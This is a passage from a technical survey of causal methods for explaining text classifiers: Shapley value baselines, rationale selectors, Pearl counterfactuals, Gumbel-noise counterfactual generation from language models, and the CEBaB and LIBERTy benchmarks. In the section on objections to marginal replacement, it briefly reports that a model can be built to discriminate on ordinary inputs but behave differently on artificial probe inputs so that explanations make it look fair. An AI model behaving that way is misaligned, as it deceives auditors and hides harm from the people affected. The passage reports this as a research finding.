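| Words kept | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
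| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only "vindictive" | 1 | 1 |
| Only the name | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With marginal replacement, the Shapley value is 0.5 for "vindictive" and 0 for the name. With conditional replacement, it is 0.35 for "vindictive" and 0.15 for the name, even though the classifier ignores the name.

### The case for marginal replacement

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a more extreme version of this example, in which the two features always agree and the ignored one gets half the credit. They argue for marginal replacement from the following premises.

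1. The outcome to explain is the classifier's output. It is not a fact about the author or the politician.
2. The features of a real article are different variables from the inputs to the classifier. The inputs normally copy the article, but a researcher can enter something else.
3. The output depends only on the inputs. Keeping the words in S therefore amounts to the intervention do(x_S) on those inputs.
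4. Inputs do not affect one another. Entering "vindictive" in one position changes nothing in the other positions, so the remaining words keep their original joint distribution, including their correlations with each other.

It follows that

E[Y | do(x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where the expectation on the right uses the marginal distribution of the remaining words. The back-door formula gives the same result, because the remaining inputs block every back-door path. The argument needs no causal graph of how people write articles. For this reason, researchers often call Shapley values with marginal replacement "interventional".

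The argument also applies to SHAP, a popular software package. Its developers defined v(S) with the conditional distribution but approximated it with the marginal one to save computation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was correct and that trying to improve it by estimating the conditional distribution is a mistake. Their experiments with linear models add little to the argument because they measure errors against a standard that gives no credit to features the model ignores, which defenders of conditional replacement would dispute.

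### Objections

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes et al. (2020) reject the separation between real features and inputs. They also define v(S) with do(x_S), but their intervention acts on the real features, so its effects carry over to other features. In one example, the season affects the temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. With marginal replacement, a 13-degree day in winter gets the same explanation as a 13-degree day in autumn, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Their method credits the season with its indirect effect through temperature, whereas marginal replacement captures only direct effects.

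In the newspaper example, their answer depends on the causal graph. If naming the politician leads authors to write "vindictive", the name gets 0.15, or 0.3 if causes always enter the calculation before their effects. If both words have a common cause, such as the author's opinion, the name gets 0, as with marginal replacement. Words in a human text often occur together because the same thought led the author to write all of them, and in that case the two approaches agree. They differ if an early word influences what the author writes next.

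A more practical objection is that marginal replacement creates unnatural inputs. If a researcher keeps "vindictive" and fills the other positions from an unrelated article, the result will rarely be a sentence. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that a model has learned little about inputs unlike its training data, yet its responses to them affect the explanation. They cite a demonstration that someone can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on ordinary inputs but behaves differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations make it look fair.

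Conditional replacement also has drawbacks. It requires a separate distribution for every subset of words, and Kumar and colleagues show that the results depend on what counts as a feature. In the example above, if the politician's first name and surname always appear together but count as two features, each gets 0.10 and "vindictive" gets 0.30. The name's total credit rises from 0.15 to 0.20, although the articles and the classifier are the same.

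*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) holds that different distributions suit different questions and none is right in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that papers state which distribution they use. It associates marginal replacement with learning how a model works, and conditional replacement with learning which features are informative in real data. It also describes a compromise that keeps the interventional definition but allows only realistic replacements. The argument by Janzing and colleagues is convincing as a definition of what a text classifier responds to, but the classifier's responses to scrambled text may be a poor guide to how it treats real articles.

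### Rationales

Some classifiers provide an explanation as part of their design. A selector picks out a few words of the text, called the rationale, and a predictor assigns the class from the rationale alone. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced this design in 2016. The selector and the predictor train together to minimise

prediction error + λ₁ × |share of words selected − target share| + λ₂ × number of breaks

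where a break is a switch between selected and unselected words. The penalties favour short, continuous passages.

An unselected word cannot reach the predictor, but it can still affect the prediction, because the selector reads the whole text. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a selector that picks a dash in negative beer reviews and leaves it out of positive ones, so the predictor only has to check for a dash. The rationale correctly shows what the predictor received, but a reader learns nothing about the beer from it.

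Rationales can also reflect correlations in the data. In a toy model by Liu and colleagues, a good brand tends to receive favourable comments about both taste and smell, and annotators rate the smell from the comments about smell. If each link holds 90% of the time, comments about taste still predict the smell rating correctly in 75.6% of reviews. To avoid this problem, *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) divides the data into environments and looks for rationales whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Researchers rarely have such environments, and three papers from 2023 use causal graphs instead.

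Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Rationalization*, assume a hidden "context prior" C that affects the text X, the rationale R and the label Y. The arrows are C → X, C → R, C → Y, X → R and R → Y. They apply the back-door formula to the selector:

P(R | do(X)) = ∑ᵢ P(R | X, cᵢ) × P(cᵢ)

Since C is hidden, the classes serve as a substitute for it. Each class has a vector cᵢ, and P(cᵢ) is the class's share of the training data. The selector uses a weighted sum of these vectors when it scores each word, and the predictor is adjusted in a similar way. The training objective is otherwise the same as in the basic design.

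This probably does not remove confounding. Yue and colleagues describe the labels as children of the hidden confounder, and adjusting for a confounder's child does not generally block the path through the confounder. A trained selector also receives only the text, so for the selector P(R | do(X)) equals P(R | X). The back-door formula seems to have inspired a useful network design without identifying a causal effect.

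Liu and colleagues use d-separation. In their graph, hidden factors such as the brand affect several parts of the text, but only some parts directly cause the label. They prove that, if the label does not affect the text, a rationale contains all the direct causes exactly when it d-separates the label from the remaining text. They therefore train the selector to minimise

D_KL(P(Ŷ | full text) ‖ P(Ŷ | rationale)) + penalties for length and breaks

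where the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how much the two predicted distributions differ. The same predictor produces both distributions and trains on full texts as well as rationales. Prediction error no longer trains the selector.

With exact probabilities, however, the average divergence equals the information about the label in the full text minus that in the rationale. The information in the full text is constant, so minimising the divergence means choosing the most informative rationale, which is the criterion that Liu and colleagues set out to replace. Their gains must therefore come from how the networks learn in practice. One plausible reason is that a predictor also trained on full texts is exposed to many dashes in positive reviews and stops relying on them.

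The gains are large. The table shows how well rationales covering about 10% of a beer review match the words that human annotators marked. The F1 score combines the share of selected words that the annotators also marked with the share of marked words that the selector found.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Invariant rationalization | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
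| Back-door adjustment | 54.6 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| d-separation | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |

Yue and colleagues also tested their method on Chinese criminal cases. It predicted the charge correctly in 89.4% of cases, compared with 85.1% for the basic design and 89.9% for a specialised legal model that gives no rationales. Liu and colleagues used BERT as the encoder and reached an F1 score of 87.1 on a less correlated set of reviews, compared with 14.7 for the basic design. They warn, however, that results with such pretrained models are very sensitive to training settings.

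These scores measure agreement with people. The graphs describe what causes the annotators' label, so the methods produce a new classifier that relies on more sensible words. They do not explain a classifier already in use. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not measure the size of any effect.

Later work focuses on the training process. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) judges a rationale by the text that remains after it is removed. Removing comments about taste leaves the smell label as predictable as before, because the comments about smell remain, so the selector gains no more from choosing taste than from choosing noise. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) shows that the selector can create a spurious correlation even when the original data contain none.

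### Necessity and sufficiency

The third causal approach to rationales uses counterfactual probabilities. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines them for a cause x and an outcome y, with x′ and y′ for their absence:

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(y′_{x′} | x, y), the probability that y would not have occurred without x, given that both occurred.
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that x would have produced y, given that neither occurred.
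- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(y_x, y′_{x′}), the probability that y would occur with x and would not occur without it.

Frequencies alone do not identify the probability of necessity, the probability of sufficiency, or the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), even without confounding. Suppose a review gets a negative label with probability 0.9 if the rationale includes the word "stale" and 0.6 if it doesn't. The label is then negative with the word in 90% of cases, and not negative without it in 40%. Both must be true in at least 30% of cases and can be true in at most 40%, so the PNS lies between 0.3 and 0.4. It is exactly 0.3 under monotonicity, the assumption that including "stale" never prevents a negative label.

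Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, apply this to each selected word while holding the rest of the selection fixed. In their causal graph, the text affects the selection, and the text and the selection together produce the label. They assume that the text contains every common cause of the selection and the label. Because monotonicity may fail during training, they use the lower bound, which is the difference between the two probabilities or zero if that difference is negative. The selector and the predictor minimise

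prediction error + λ × length penalty − μ × average of log(PNSⱼ + 1)

where PNSⱼ is the lower bound for word j. To save computation, the average covers only a random sample of the selected words.

On beer reviews, the F1 scores were 28.0 for appearance, 39.0 for aroma and 26.5 for palate, compared with 26.8, 30.1 and 23.6 for the same network without the PNS term. These figures are not comparable with those in the earlier table, because Zhang and colleagues used different annotations and did not require continuous passages.

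In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to the start of each training review, chosen so that it matched the label 80% of the time. For aroma, their selector picked 37.9% of the planted marks, compared with 97.4% for the basic design and 40.3% for invariant rationalization. For palate, the figures were 3.0%, 55.7% and 7.2%. The PNS term evidently helps, but it does not reliably keep a spurious mark out of the rationale.

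The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) becomes much simpler when applied to a classifier's own decision, because removing a word either changes the decision or does not. Zhang and colleagues get values between 0 and 1 because they treat the predictor's probabilities as the chances of different labels.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines both terms without counterfactuals. Sufficiency is the share of inputs with a certain feature that receive a given output, and necessity is the share of inputs with that output that have the feature. A word that merely accompanies the real cause can therefore score highly on both. The counterfactual definitions also omit part of how an outcome was caused. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan decision in which a failed check stopped the applicant's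 credit from affecting the outcome. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) of credit does not reflect this, because it does not hold the result of the check fixed.

### Concepts that no single word carries

The effects of individual words do not simply add up to the effect of the concept they express. Suppose an article calls a politician "masterful", "sunny" and "gracious", and the classifier's score for "positive" is 0.9 if at least one warm adjective is present and 0.3 otherwise. Deleting any one of the three does not change the score, so each has a PNS of zero. Deleting all three lowers the score by 0.6. Shapley values would give each adjective 0.2, which adds up to the correct total, but choosing which values to add requires already knowing which words express warmth.

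A list of the words that express a concept is rarely complete, and an author can convey warmth by omitting a criticism that readers would expect, which leaves no word to delete. The same word can also express several concepts. In a restaurant review, "cold" may describe both the soup and the waiter, so deleting it changes what the review conveys about both the food and the service. To change only the opinion of the food, a researcher has to edit every passage that expresses it, keep the rest, and still produce a realistic review.

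## Counterfactuals about a single text

A researcher who rewrites a favourable restaurant review so that it criticises the food is making a counterfactual claim about what its author would have written after a bad meal. This claim must account for what the original review reveals about the author and the evening, unlike a claim about an intervention on reviews in general.

### Abduction, action and prediction

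Pearl defines the counterfactual value of an outcome Y as

Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u)

M_x is the model after do(X = x), and the exogenous variables keep the values u that they had in reality. Since nobody observes u directly, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the exogenous variables from the evidence e, which means replacing their distribution P(u) with P(u | e).
2. Action: replace the equation for X with the constant x.
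3. Prediction: compute Y in the altered model, using the inferred exogenous variables.

For example, suppose a review contains 3 + 4F + U positive words. F is 1 if the diner liked the food and 0 otherwise. U is the diner's exuberance, which is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. The classifier's score for "positive" is the number of positive words divided by ten. Suppose a diner who liked the food wrote a review that scores 0.9. The review contains nine positive words, so U = 2. Setting F to 0 and keeping U at 2 gives five positive words and a score of 0.5. The individual effect of changing F from 1 to 0 on this review's score is therefore −0.4.

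If every diner disliked the food, the average score would be 0.3. This diner's counterfactual score is higher because exuberant people find something nice to say even about a bad meal. The counterfactual score is less certain when we have less evidence. If we know only that the diner liked the food and the review scored at least 0.7, U could be 0 or 2, so the counterfactual score is 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability.

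*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that the procedure covers all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Without the abduction step, it gives the result of an intervention, here the average of 0.3. Without the action step, it gives an association, such as the average score of 0.8 among reviews that scored at least 0.7 and were written by diners who liked the food.

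Pearl's definition keeps the background conditions and changes one of the causal laws. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) examines the opposite approach, which keeps the laws and changes the background conditions to ones that would have led to the different value. For example, if this diner had disliked the food, the kitchen might have been short of staff that evening, and then the service would have been slow as well. This mixes the effect of the food with that of the staffing, so researchers who want to isolate one concept use Pearl's definition.

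### Why experiments do not settle counterfactuals

The calculation for the exuberant diner relied on an exact equation for the review, including how the noise enters it. An experiment cannot determine that equation. Let X be 1 if a diner liked the food, let Y be 1 if the review mentions the waiter, and let U be a fair coin that stands for the diner's habits. The equation for Y could be Y = U, or it could be Y = X xor U, which is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1.

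| | Y = U | Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Diners with U = 1 | Always mention the waiter | Mention the waiter only after bad food |
| Diners with U = 0 | Never mention the waiter | Mention the waiter only after good food |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 0)) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An experimenter who serves good or bad food at random will find that half the reviews of each mention the waiter, whichever equation is true. Suppose one diner disliked the food and mentioned the waiter, so X = 0 and Y = 1. Abduction gives U = 1 under both equations. If the food had been good, the review would still have mentioned the waiter under the first equation, since Y = U = 1, but not under the equation with xor, since 1 xor 1 = 0.

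The difference also affects explanations of a classifier. Suppose the score for "positive" is 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.1Y, so mentioning the waiter lowers the score by 0.1. This diner's review scores 0.2. If the food had been good, it would have scored 0.6 if Y = U and 0.7 if Y = X xor U, so the individual effect is 0.4 or 0.5. The average effect over all diners is 0.4 in both cases.

As in the trial where the survival rate was one half with or without the treatment, more data cannot settle the question, so an assumption is needed. If good food never keeps a diner from mentioning the waiter, Y = U is the only possibility left. People who edit texts by hand make such assumptions without stating them. An editor who reverses the opinion of the food but leaves the sentence about the waiter unchanged has in effect chosen Y = U.

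### Counterfactual explanations

Much of the literature on explaining classifiers uses the word "counterfactual" in another sense. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to help people subject to automated decisions. In their example, a bank turns down a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 and says it would have granted the loan at £45,000. The applicant learns something useful about the decision, and perhaps how to get a better one, without understanding the algorithm.

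For a classifier f and an input x, a counterfactual explanation is the solution x′ of

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where d measures the distance between the inputs and y′ is a different output from the one x received. For a text, this is the smallest edit that flips the label. Wachter and colleagues state that their approach does not rely on knowledge of the causal structure of the world. They also doubt that the closest solution is always the most helpful one, and suggest giving people several.

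*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five ways of finding such edits. It uses them to explain a BERT classifier's predictions on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. In SST-2, the classifier labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and in QNLI it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

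- HotFlip (2018) replaces words or parts of words, using the classifier's gradients to find the substitutions that change the output most.
- CLOSS (2021) also uses gradients, but considers only substitutes that a language model rates as plausible in that position.
- Polyjuice (2021) rewrites the sentence with a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences and counterfactuals.
- FIZLE (2024) prompts GPT-4-Turbo to write the new text. Its "guided" variant first asks the model which words are important.

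The table gives the share of edits that flipped the label, the similarity between the old and new text (1 means identical), and the perplexity, which measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the new text. Lower perplexity suggests more natural language.

| Method | SST-2: flipped | Similarity | Perplexity | QNLI: flipped | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
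| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

CLOSS flipped the label most often, while the methods that used a language model to rewrite the text produced more natural sentences. McAleese and Keane say these methods had low flip rates on QNLI because they lack access to the classifier's gradients. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since far more capable language models have replaced GPT-2 and GPT-4-Turbo.

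The flip rate is a sensible measure of success for Wachter and colleagues' purpose, because they search for any edit that produces a chosen output. It does not suit Pearl's procedure, which sets the cause and then determines the output. If someone changes "I liked the movie" to "I hated the movie" and the classifier still outputs "positive", the edit has failed as a counterfactual explanation. It may still be exactly what the reviewer would have written after a worse film. In that case, the individual effect of the reviewer's opinion on the label is zero, which is an important finding about the classifier.

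Such a search may also find an edit that changes no concept, or one that changes two at once. HotFlip, for example, does not check whether its substitutions make sense, so it may flip a label by inserting an unrelated word to which the classifier is sensitive. The definition holds all other variables constant, while Pearl's lets a change affect the variables that depend on it. If the applicant had earned more, they might also have had larger savings and fewer debts, and so might have got the loan with an income below £45,000.

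The two senses of "counterfactual" agree if the text itself is the variable that changes. Since the classifier's equation has no noise term, "if the text had been x′, the label would have been y′" is true in Pearl's sense whenever f(x′) = y′. The two senses differ on which x′ would have resulted if the diner's opinion had been different.

### Language models as structural causal models

To find that x′, a researcher needs the function g that produces the text. This function is unknown for a human author but almost completely known for a language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one at random. Like P(y | do(x)) in the example with the waiter, these probabilities show how often each token would appear. They do not show which token would have appeared on this occasion if the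 prompt had been different, because that depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers.

Two groups independently proposed the same answer in 2024. They write each draw as

token = the t with the largest value of log p_t + U_t

where p_t is the probability of token t and the noise terms U_t are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. A known theorem guarantees that token t then wins with probability p_t, so the model writes as it did before. But the text is now a deterministic function of the prompt and the noise, as a structural causal model requires. The counterfactual text is the one that the model writes from the changed prompt with the same noise. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) had introduced this construction for sequences of decisions.

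Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, control the sampler, so they can save the state of the random number generator at every token and reuse it instead of inferring the noise. In one test, Llama 3 8B had written a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island, reaches for its treasure and loses everything. They changed the captain's name to Maeve in the opening sentence and let the model continue. With fresh noise, the plot diverged after a few words, whereas with the original noise the next sentence stayed the same, but Maeve then wished for her lost love to return and the story ended happily. The model's probabilities evidently depend on details that seem irrelevant to the plot.

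They also had the model invent census records for 114 people. The median income was the same for men and women, but when they changed a man's sex to female and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise, his income usually stayed the same or fell. The reverse change usually left a woman's income the same or raised it. Sex had a moderate total effect on income, and also a moderate direct effect when occupation and the other attributes before income were held fixed. The total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect did.

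Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, start from a text whose noise nobody recorded, so they infer it by abduction. The observed token must have had the highest value of log p_t + U_t, so they draw that highest value first. They then draw a value for every other token from a Gumbel distribution cut off at that maximum, and subtract log p_t from each value to get the noise. Repeating this for each position gives a random sample from P(u | text).

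Ravfogel and colleagues also used the method to check model edits for side effects. After an edit meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL, they regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. About 55% of the new sentences mentioned Rome and 45% still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became Pope Hadrian. They note that small differences between tokens accumulate quickly. One likely reason is that the noise is tied to positions in the text, so an extra word early in the new version pairs each later word with noise that the sampler drew for its neighbour.

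### Choosing the noise

Many samplers reproduce the same probabilities but lead to different counterfactuals. Suppose a language model writes restaurant reviews from a prompt. The prompt says that the food was good, and the model writes "The waiter was slow". A researcher then changes the prompt to say that the food was bad. The probabilities for the last word, invented for illustration, are as follows.

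| | slow | rude | friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Bad food | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With shared Gumbel noise, the probability that the observed word t stays is

1 / (p_t × ∑ₛ max(p_s / p_t, p′_s / p′_t))

where p and p′ are the old and new probabilities and s runs over all words. For "slow" this is 1 / (0.5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.6)) = 0.83.

A more common sampler arranges the vocabulary in a fixed order, draws a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and picks the word at which the cumulative probability reaches that number. If the order is "rude", "slow", "friendly", then "slow" occupies the range from 0.2 to 0.7 with good food and from 0.4 to 0.9 with bad food. Changing the food from good to bad therefore turns "slow" into "rude" in 40% of cases, when the number is below 0.4. If the order is "slow", "rude", "friendly", then "slow" occupies the range from 0 to 0.5 with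 either food, so it never changes. The *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation* paper uses a similar example to show that reordering the categories can change the counterfactual without changing any interventional distribution.

Gumbel noise does not depend on an arbitrary order. It also guarantees counterfactual stability, which means that another word can replace the observed one only if the change in the prompt multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the observed word's. Here "rude" can replace "slow" because its probability doubles, but "friendly" cannot. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while the probability of the only other token falls. If the sampler produced the first token originally, it will produce it again. In their tests, counterfactual texts generated with Gumbel noise were the most similar to the originals,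 followed by those from the uniform sampler and then by texts generated with fresh noise.

Ravfogel and colleagues show that if a sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to each of three or more tokens' log probabilities and picks the token with the largest sum, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. But this result assumes a sampler of that form, and other samplers also satisfy counterfactual stability. Both groups acknowledge that stability is not appropriate for every purpose.

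*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* rejects the construction as a general account of counterfactuals. Real samplers use pseudorandom numbers that may depend on the time of day. If one took this literally, the answer to "what would the model have written?" could be different on a Tuesday and a Wednesday. The Gumbel method avoids this by substituting a sampler of its own, on the assumption that the language model remains the same. The paper proposes to treat each token as truly random, with no hidden noise behind it. It proves that the counterfactual distribution for a changed prompt is then simply the model's ordinary distribution for that prompt:

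P(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*)

Here x and y are the actual prompt and text, and x* and y* are the counterfactual ones. A researcher only has to run the model again, which is possible even with commercial models whose samplers are inaccessible. The researcher can also enforce stability by excluding the words that would violate it. The table compares the options for the waiter example.

| Sampling method | slow | rude | friendly |
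|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Gumbel noise | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Shared uniform number (rude, slow, friendly) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Shared uniform number (slow, rude, friendly) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New run | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| New run, stable words only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |

Another objection in the paper is that Gumbel noise has effects beyond stability. In one example, the observed outcome becomes impossible and the model gives the two remaining outcomes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but the Gumbel method gives 0.35 and 0.65. This shift compensates for the tendency of the other outcomes to persist when they are the observed ones, so that the overall frequencies match the model's probabilities. Excluding unstable words from a new run doesn't compensate in this way. In the example with the waiter, applying the exclusion to all reviews written about good food results in 54% of the rewritten reviews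 calling the waiter rude, although the model would do so in only 40% of reviews about bad food.

The first four methods in the table give the correct frequencies overall, so they agree on the average effect of the food on any classifier. They disagree about individual reviews because they differ in what they include in u. A new run holds only the evening fixed and lets the wording vary, which fits the definition of the individual causal concept effect as a mean over possible wordings. Shared noise also holds the author's random choices of words fixed. Lemberger and Saillenfest's method is closer to a new run, but it works inside a classifier's representations. It gives each value of a concept its own noise term, so the observed text gives no information about the noise for the other values.

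The choice between a new run and shared noise matters when a researcher compares a review with a single rewritten version. After a new run, the waiter is no longer slow in half the rewritten reviews. If the classifier reacts to words about the service, part of the difference in scores comes from this chance change of wording, and the researcher has to average over many rewrites to remove it. Shared noise reduces this problem but makes the result depend on the sampler. The nondeterministic paper describes closeness to the original output as a disadvantage for counterfactual explanations, which need a small change in the input that leads to a very different output.

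All of this assumes that a language model wrote the original text, which researchers can ensure by generating both versions themselves, as Toker and colleagues do. For a review by a human diner, abduction with Gumbel noise would infer the random numbers with which a language model could have produced the same words. These numbers don't represent the diner's temperament or memories of the evening. Chatzi and colleagues warn that their counterfactuals may conflict with people's understanding of cause and effect, because the counterfactuals follow the associations the language model has learned. If the model associates bad food with rude waiters, it may make the waiter rude in the rewritten review, even if the food and service at the actual restaurant were unrelated.

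## Estimating concept effects with counterfactual texts

Comparing a classifier's outputs for a text and its counterfactual requires no access to the classifier's internals, but someone has to supply the counterfactual. Researchers have paid people to write counterfactuals, prompted language models to generate them, and searched existing collections for substitutes.

### Human edits of restaurant reviews

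Researchers used to judge explanation methods mainly by whether they agreed with one another, because nobody knew the true effects. Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB in 2022 to provide a reference for those effects. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews to meet goals such as making the opinion of the food negative, and tried to keep everything else the same. The goals cover four aspects of a meal: food, service, ambiance and noise. A review can be positive or negative about each aspect, or not mention it.

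The edits expanded the collection to 15,089 texts. Groups of five workers then labelled the aspects of every text and gave it one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the editor had met the goal.

Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raises human readers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and the same change for noise raises them by 0.72. For a BERT classifier trained on the reviews, the effects are 1.90 and 0.75 stars. Changing the description of the service raises the classifier's rating by 1.42 stars but the human rating by 0.98, so the classifier seems to give service too much weight.

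To test an explanation method, researchers give it the original review and the requested change, but not the edited review. The method estimates the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE), a vector with one number per class. The ICaCE error is the average distance between this estimate and the actual difference between the classifier's two outputs. Abraham and colleagues measure the distance in three ways:

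- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two vectors.
- The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it compares only their directions.
- The norm difference is the difference between their lengths, so it ignores their directions.

Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of "negative", "neutral" and "positive" by −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and a method estimates changes of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The cosine distance is only 0.03, because the estimated and true effects have almost the same direction. The L2 distance is 0.24 and the norm difference is 0.23, because the estimated effect is little more than half the true size.

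Abraham and colleagues tested six methods, including TCAV, Shapley values for concepts, and two methods that remove a concept from the classifier's representations. They also tried a simple baseline that predicts the aspect labels of all reviews, picks a random review by another diner with the labels the edited review should have, and uses the classifier's output on that review. This is a form of matching, which estimates effects by comparing similar cases. The baseline was the best method overall, and only two others equalled it on any of the three distances.

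The comparison was not quite even, because the baseline uses the target value of the concept and the predicted labels of all four aspects, while TCAV and some of the other methods use neither. Part of the baseline's lead therefore comes from having more information. But that information is easy to obtain, and access to the network's internals did not make up for lacking it.

### Training a proxy

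The methods in that comparison did not learn from the edited reviews. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained an explainer on them. A causal proxy model starts as a copy of the explained model N and learns two tasks. Given a review x, it has to reproduce N's output for x. Given x and a special marker t that stands for a change such as "food becomes negative", it has to produce N's output for the edited review x̃. Training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

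CE(N(x), P(x)) + CE(N(x̃), P(x; t))

P is the proxy, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is larger the more two sets of class probabilities differ. After training, the proxy estimates the effect of a change without an edited review. A second version replaces the marker with an interchange intervention, which gives the proxy the new concept value by copying in part of the internal state it produces for another review.

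For a BERT classifier, the best earlier methods had an L2 error of 0.74. The marker version had an error of 0.45 when trained on 19,684 pairs with human edits, and 0.63 when trained on 74,574 pairs in which a review with suitable labels replaced the edit. Extra data alone did not help much, because when Wu and colleagues added the human edits to the training data of an older method that predicts the output from the concept labels, its error only fell from 0.74 to 0.73.

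They also prompted GPT-3 to write the missing reviews. For a RoBERTa classifier, this gave an L2 error of 0.48, compared with 0.78 for the best earlier method. The proxies were usually slightly better than GPT-3, but each model being explained needs its own proxy, while a generated review can be used with any classifier.

### Generated and matched reviews

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, by Gat, Calderon and colleagues, compared generating counterfactuals with several kinds of matching in 2023. The generation method prompts a language model to change one concept and keep certain confounders fixed, with the prompt based on the causal graph. In one example, a patient describes a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. The same disease can cause both the cough and the loss of taste, so the prompt keeps the loss of taste fixed when the cough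 becomes milder. A cough can also cause a sore throat. For the direct effect of the cough, the prompt keeps the sore throat fixed too, and for the total effect it allows the sore throat to change. GPT-4 then made the sore throat milder in one version and left it alone in another. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not make such changes with the right frequency.

For matching, an encoder turns each review into a vector, and the method picks the most similar review that has the target value of the concept. Gat and colleagues trained an encoder for this purpose on edits by ChatGPT. Suppose the original review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about the waiter, and the service is to become positive. The encoder learns to rank candidates in this order:

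1. the same review with a friendly waiter
2. a different review that praises the food, the ambiance and the service
3. the original review with the wrong concept changed
4. a review that differs in other concepts as well

Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than generation. Both approaches can average over several counterfactual texts. The table shows the mean of the three distances on CEBaB, averaged over five classifiers and 24 concept changes.

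| Source of the counterfactual | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the specially trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the target value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

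Generation was clearly better than matching. The baseline that had beaten the established methods in 2022 was only modestly better than choosing a random review with the right opinion of the food, which shows how poor those methods were. Much of matching's error came from the collection of candidate texts. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the collection, the specially trained encoder usually found them, and its error with one text fell from 0.52 to 0.09.

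Gat and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for counterfactuals. They call an explanation method order-faithful if it gives one concept change a higher average score than another exactly when the first change has the larger causal concept effect (CaCE). A method can meet this condition even if its scores are on an arbitrary scale. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, and that every method that uses only observed data fails to be order-faithful for some causal process. The second proof adds a hidden confounder that leaves the observed texts unchanged but reverses the order of two effects.

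This second part is the familiar point that observations alone do not determine causal effects. The first part is less useful in practice because it assumes that the classifier's average output for the approximate counterfactuals equals its average output under the intervention. This assumption rules out systematic errors, which a language model that edits reviews may well make.

### A benchmark with known equations

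Human editors also have to guess what a diner would have written. The benchmark *LIBERTy* (Toker et al., January 2026) avoids this by generating every text in its three datasets from an explicit structural causal model.

| Dataset | Text | What the classifier predicts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
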